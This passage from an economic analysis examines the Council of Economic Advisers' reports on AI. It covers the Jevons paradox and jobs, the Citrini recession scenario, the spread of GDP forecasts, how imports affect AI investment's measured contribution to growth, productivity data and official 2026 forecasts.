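| 0% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 92 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 100 |
| 30% | 1,300 | 108 |

Employment grows only if demand rises by more than 20 percent. If translators' pay stays the same and is the only cost, the price of a document can fall by about 17 percent, and that drop must raise demand by more than 20 percent. If pay is only half the cost, the price can fall by about 8 percent, but demand must still rise by more than 20 percent. So the paradox is most likely where labor is most of the cost and demand responds strongly to price.

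Besides coal, the CEA's examples of Jevons' paradox include irrigation water, lighting and roads. Its chapter also contains a counterexample, though the CEA did not present it as one. Agriculture employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015. Farmers became much more productive, but demand for food did not grow enough to keep that share of workers on farms. Most of their descendants found work in other industries. That is reassuring about total employment, but a shift across generations would do little for a 50-year-old translator who loses work to AI.

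To test whether the paradox holds for an occupation, researchers would need to track output per worker, prices, sales and employment together. If output per worker rises and prices don't fall, the second condition has failed. Economists at the American Economic Association session warned that this could easily happen, because many markets that stand to gain from AI may lack strong competition, which could let firms keep the savings as profit. Makridis and Johnston estimated that workers received only about 29 cents of each additional dollar of output from AI. If prices fall but sales grow more slowly than output per worker, the third condition has failed and the occupation will shrink. Data for this test are scarce because household surveys record people's occupations but little about their employers, while most business surveys do the reverse.

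The CEA cites radiologists as a possible example of the paradox, but they may not meet the first condition. In an experiment summarized by the American Economic Association, AI help did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The experiment measured accuracy rather than speed, so AI may still save radiologists time. But their employment could instead be high because patients need more scans.

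### The Citrini scenario

On February 22, 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario written as a memo from 2028. In it, AI leads companies to lay off workers, who then spend less, unemployment passes 10 percent and the stock market falls 38 percent. Actual stock prices fell the next day. Pierre Yared, the CEA's acting chair, responded that the report "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He argued that AI will either raise production, income and spending, or fail to deliver on its promise.

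Yared is right that whatever the economy produces becomes somebody's income, so AI cannot make the country produce much more while total income collapses. But the accounting does not determine who receives the income. Production could rise while employment falls, with the gains going to the owners of companies and data centers. The accounting also holds in a recession. If laid-off workers cut their spending and nobody else makes up for it, companies produce less and total income falls too. Whether that happens depends on how much the owners spend or invest, and on how the government and the Federal Reserve respond. To match the scenario, the unemployment rate would have to rise by more than six percentage points from its November 2026 level.

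## Estimates of AI's effect on GDP

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) gave no figure for AI's effect on growth in its 2024 chapter. It mentioned that Goldman Sachs and the consulting firm McKinsey had begun adjusting their forecasts for AI but did not repeat their numbers. Most of its discussion explained why any gain might arrive late and be hard to see.

### Why the CEA gave no figure in 2024

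Technologies spread at different speeds. More than 90 percent of American households had a microwave within 30 years of its invention, while flush toilets took over a century to reach that share because they needed running water. AI has requirements too. The CEA pointed out that many firms don't collect the data an AI system would need, and that when the stakes are high, firms may avoid a system that is sometimes wrong.

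Even firms that adopt a technology may gain little until they reorganize around it. When electricity became cheaper than steam, factory owners switched slowly because new machines cost a lot and saved little. The large gains came when they built new factories, which no longer had to be next to a steam plant or built upward around a drive shaft.

Computers also raised productivity growth roughly two decades late, as the internet was spreading. The CEA could not tell whether the gain was slow to arrive or had depended on the internet. The faster growth was also probably temporary, raising the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

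Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose employees spend a tenth of their time learning to use AI and rewriting procedures. Their hours count as work, but what they learn doesn't count as output, so the firm looks about 10 percent less productive while it is investing. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA under President Barack Obama, described such firms in July 2026. He said some companies had hired many people to work out how to use AI and had no extra output yet, while most had barely begun and perhaps a tenth had gained a lot.

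These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't limit the eventual gain. They mainly mean that the weak productivity figures of 2024 were poor evidence against a large gain.

### The forecasts the CEA collected in 2026

Nearly all the estimates that the Council of Economic Advisers published in 2026 came from other sources. It listed nine studies but did not build a model, weight the studies or choose among them. Four are academic or research papers by Daron Acemoglu; Cristian Alonso and colleagues; Robin Hanson; and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, whose paper the Bank for International Settlements published. The others come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, and from Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

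The last column below, which is not in the CEA's original table, converts each forecast with a fixed horizon to extra growth per year. For example, Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7 percent increase over ten years becomes about 0.7 percentage point a year, because the tenth root of 1.07 is about 1.007.

| Study | Region | Horizon | Effect on level of GDP | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
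| Acemoglu (2024) | US | 10 years | 0.9 to 1.6% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | US | 10 years | 1.5% | 0.1 points |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | US | 8 years | 1.8 to 4% | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| McKinsey (2023) | Global | Long run | 2.4 to 4.1% | No fixed horizon |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | US | Long run | 4.7 to 19.5% | No fixed horizon |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Global | 10 years | 7% | 0.7 points |
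| PwC (2025) | Global | 10 years | 1 to 15% | 0.1 to 1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | US | 10 years | 20 to 45% | 1.8 to 3.8 points |
| Hanson (2001) | Global | None given | "See note" | 45% growth every year |

The range of 1 to more than 45 percent mixes forecasts for the United States with global ones, and ten-year forecasts with open-ended ones. The CEA also reports PwC's estimate inconsistently. Its table gives a range of 1 to 15 percent, which spans both low and high estimates, but its text gives 8 to 15 percent and calls the estimate high.

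The words "more than" in the CEA's range seem to come from confusing the level of GDP with its growth rate. The highest forecast for the level of GDP, from Aldasoro and colleagues, is an increase of exactly 45 percent. Hanson's 45 percent is an annual growth rate. After ten years, an economy with a 45 percent increase in level is 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been, while one growing 45 percent a year is about 41 times its original size. In its January paper, the CEA entered "≥45%" for Hanson in the column for GDP levels. It replaced this with "See note" in April but did not change the range in the text.

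For comparison, the CEA cited a 2010 estimate that the information technology revolution had raised US GDP by about 14 percent. Only three of the eight forecasts of AI's effect on the level of GDP reach 14 percent, even at the top of their ranges. Most of these forecasters evidently did not expect AI's effect on GDP to match that of computers and the internet within a decade.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

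Acemoglu's estimate is low because he based it on the kinds of tasks that current AI models are meant to perform. On that basis, he wrote, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He expected AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. His GDP estimate is somewhat higher because firms that become more productive also tend to invest more. Aldasoro and colleagues instead assumed that AI would affect every sector of the economy at least somewhat.

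Changing this assumption about breadth alone can move a forecast from the bottom of the table to near the top, even if AI is no better at any given task. The productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI changes, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. If AI changes 5 percent of all work and makes it 15 percent cheaper, the gain is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. If the same saving applied to all work, the gain would be 15 percent.

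Both assumptions look doubtful. The "current" models in Acemoglu's 2024 paper are now old, and later models can do much more. But many firms have barely begun to use AI, so a sector that it affects "somewhat" may not gain much.

Alonso and colleagues' range is wide because it is uncertain which workers AI would replace. According to the CEA, the high estimate for the United States, 19.5 percent, applies if AI substitutes more for unskilled workers than for skilled ones. Income would then be distributed less equally even as the country grew richer, though the CEA presented the estimate only as growth.

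### The 1.3 percent from AI investment

The CEA made one calculation of its own about AI and GDP. It estimated that AI investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, which amounts to an increase of about 0.65 percent over the two quarters. But in a footnote, the CEA described the 1.3 percent as the effect on "the level of GDP", so a reader could easily think the effect was twice as large as estimated.

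The CEA did not explain which spending it counted, and in April it added only "CEA calculations" as a source. Its chapter allows a rough check because it reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software was more than $125 billion a year higher in the second quarter of 2025 than at the end of 2024. That is roughly 0.4 percent of a GDP of about $30 trillion. The difference from the CEA's estimate may come from other spending it counted, such as data center buildings, or from adjusting for prices.

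It also didn't explain how it treated imports, which matter more. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Mexico, investment rises by $1 million, net exports fall by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. AI spending directly raises GDP only to the extent that people and firms in the United States supply what it pays for.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), subtracts imported equipment from technology investment's contribution to GDP growth. This reduces the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point of annualized growth to almost 0.3 point. The second-quarter contribution, also without imports, was 0.6 point. Together, the two quarters' contributions raise GDP by a little over 0.2 percent, about a third of the increase implied by the CEA's figure, which probably includes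 imports.

This subtraction may be slightly too large. Carpinelli and colleagues warned that official statistics could miss some AI investment and some of the income that American companies earn on hardware made abroad. They also added up what technology industries produced, instead of what companies bought, and got 0.5 and 0.7 points for the two quarters. Those figures include much ordinary computing work but are still only about half of the CEA's number.

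Furman's estimates show how much the treatment of imports matters. In September 2025, he calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annualized rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This calculation removes the investment but not the imports that came with it.

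A year later, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman 2026) accounted for imports and found a much smaller effect. Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if data center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, which matches the CEA's number only by coincidence. He assumed that 75 percent of the additional spending went to imports. In the model, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the consumer spending encouraged by the rise in the stock market.

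The CEA credited AI investment with more growth in six months than Furman did in more than two years. The estimates differ partly because Furman's model allows for the higher interest rates that a boom brings, which hold back housing and other investment, while simple accounting does not. Furman's estimate is so low mostly because of imports. He called it "just one model, not the definitive truth".

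The CEA's comparison of AI with the railroads was better supported, but it used two different measures. Its footnote lists railroad investment as a share of GDP, which peaked at 2.6 percent in 1854, next to AI's contribution to growth. Furman estimates that investment in data centers and the equipment in them is already about 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger boom than the railroads.

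### Whether investment can rule out low forecasts

The CEA's investment figure does not rule out the lowest estimates in the table, although the CEA wrote that it was "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". Even with imports included, the increase is 0.65 percent, which is smaller than the lowest estimate of 0.9 percent.

The two numbers also measure different things. Acemoglu forecast what AI will add to output as businesses adopt it, while spending on data centers counts toward GDP even if the centers turn out to be useless. Furman's model suggests that if the data center boom and the stock gains ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter point the year after.

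A better version of the CEA's argument is that companies would not spend this much unless they expected large returns. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) formalizes this argument. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They calculate that the spending is consistent with a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is evidence against very low expectations for AI, but it reflects only what a few companies expect for one sector. The CEA also cautioned that not every AI investment will be profitable.

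### What to watch while productivity lags

Because total factor productivity responds late, the CEA proposed tracking investment, the performance of AI models, and adoption. It reasoned that spending leads to better and cheaper models, more people then use them, and productivity rises as a result.

Most of its indicators were rising very fast. The computing power used to train a model had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had doubled every seven months for six years. Prices for a given level of performance were falling at least ninefold a year.

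AI adoption figures depend heavily on how adoption is measured. The CEA reported that 78 percent of organizations used AI in 2024, that 45 percent of businesses paid for an AI subscription by early 2026, and that about 10 percent of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. The last and lowest figure is the most relevant to productivity.

All of these indicators could rise for years without any gain in output per hour. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, Soto and Thieu, 2026) proposed a similar set for the Federal Reserve but put productivity and labor in a separate group, which seems wise.

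So far, the productivity data are weak. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity (TFP) grew by just 0.07 percent once the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas disagrees and sees signs of AI in the upward revision to the data in early 2026. The TFP figure makes that hard to accept for now, though the CEA's history of computers suggests that the absence of a gain this early means little.

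### AI that could do all human work

The CEA's analysis mostly excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could perform every intellectual task humans can. The CEA accepted Hanson's argument that an AI able to do all human work would lead to explosive growth and a very different world.

The argument depends on bottlenecks. Suppose a product takes ten equally long steps, and AI does nine of them at almost no cost. A worker can then produce at most ten times as much, because the last step still takes a person. If AI also does the tenth step, companies can expand as fast as they can build machines, and the machines can build more machines. At Hanson's growth rate of 45 percent a year, the economy would double in less than two years.

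But Hanson's scenario covers all human tasks, while the CEA defined AGI by intellectual ones. If AI could do every office job but not repair a pipe, physical work would remain a large bottleneck. The CEA treated the two scenarios as the same, so it did not consider AI that can do only intellectual tasks, which may well arrive before AI that can do all of them.

The CEA's forecasts leave out AGI, which is defensible because ordinary forecasting methods are of little use for an economy that doesn't need workers. But the CEA noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it, so its forecasts hold only if none of them succeeds within about ten years. The CEA's description of AI agents as unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves is also out of date. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question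 in mathematics, as one sign that AI is already speeding up research.

Faster research could raise growth for a long time even without AGI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares technologies by how long their effects last. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, but the effect of a technology that keeps producing new inventions would not fade in the same way. The paper treats AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. The CEA's table has rows for a one-time gain and for explosive growth, but none for this intermediate possibility.

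### Official forecasts in 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included 0.1 percentage point of additional growth a year from AI in its February 2026 forecast, which makes output 1 percent higher in 2036, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026). That is at the bottom of the CEA's table. A month earlier, the CEA had thought that investment ruled out estimates this low. CBO (2026) projected growth of 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, with slower labor force growth, among other things, offsetting the gains from generative AI and other factors.

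Furman is more optimistic. He told Yicai that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total since 2019. He expected growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, rather than the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI caused that entire increase and it lasted a decade, GDP would be about 10 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which is between Goldman Sachs's forecast and the top of PwC's.

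The White House has forecast faster growth than either, without stating how much of it would come from AI. In early 2026, administration officials projected growth of 3 to 4 percent for the year amid rising investment in factories and AI data centers, according to the reporters Lawder and Cowan. Over the longer term, the administration expects 3.0 percent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. The CEA attributes much of its expected growth to tax cuts and deregulation. If these policies added nothing beyond what CBO already assumes, AI would have to contribute about 1.3 points a year to close the gap, nearly as much as in PwC's highest forecast.
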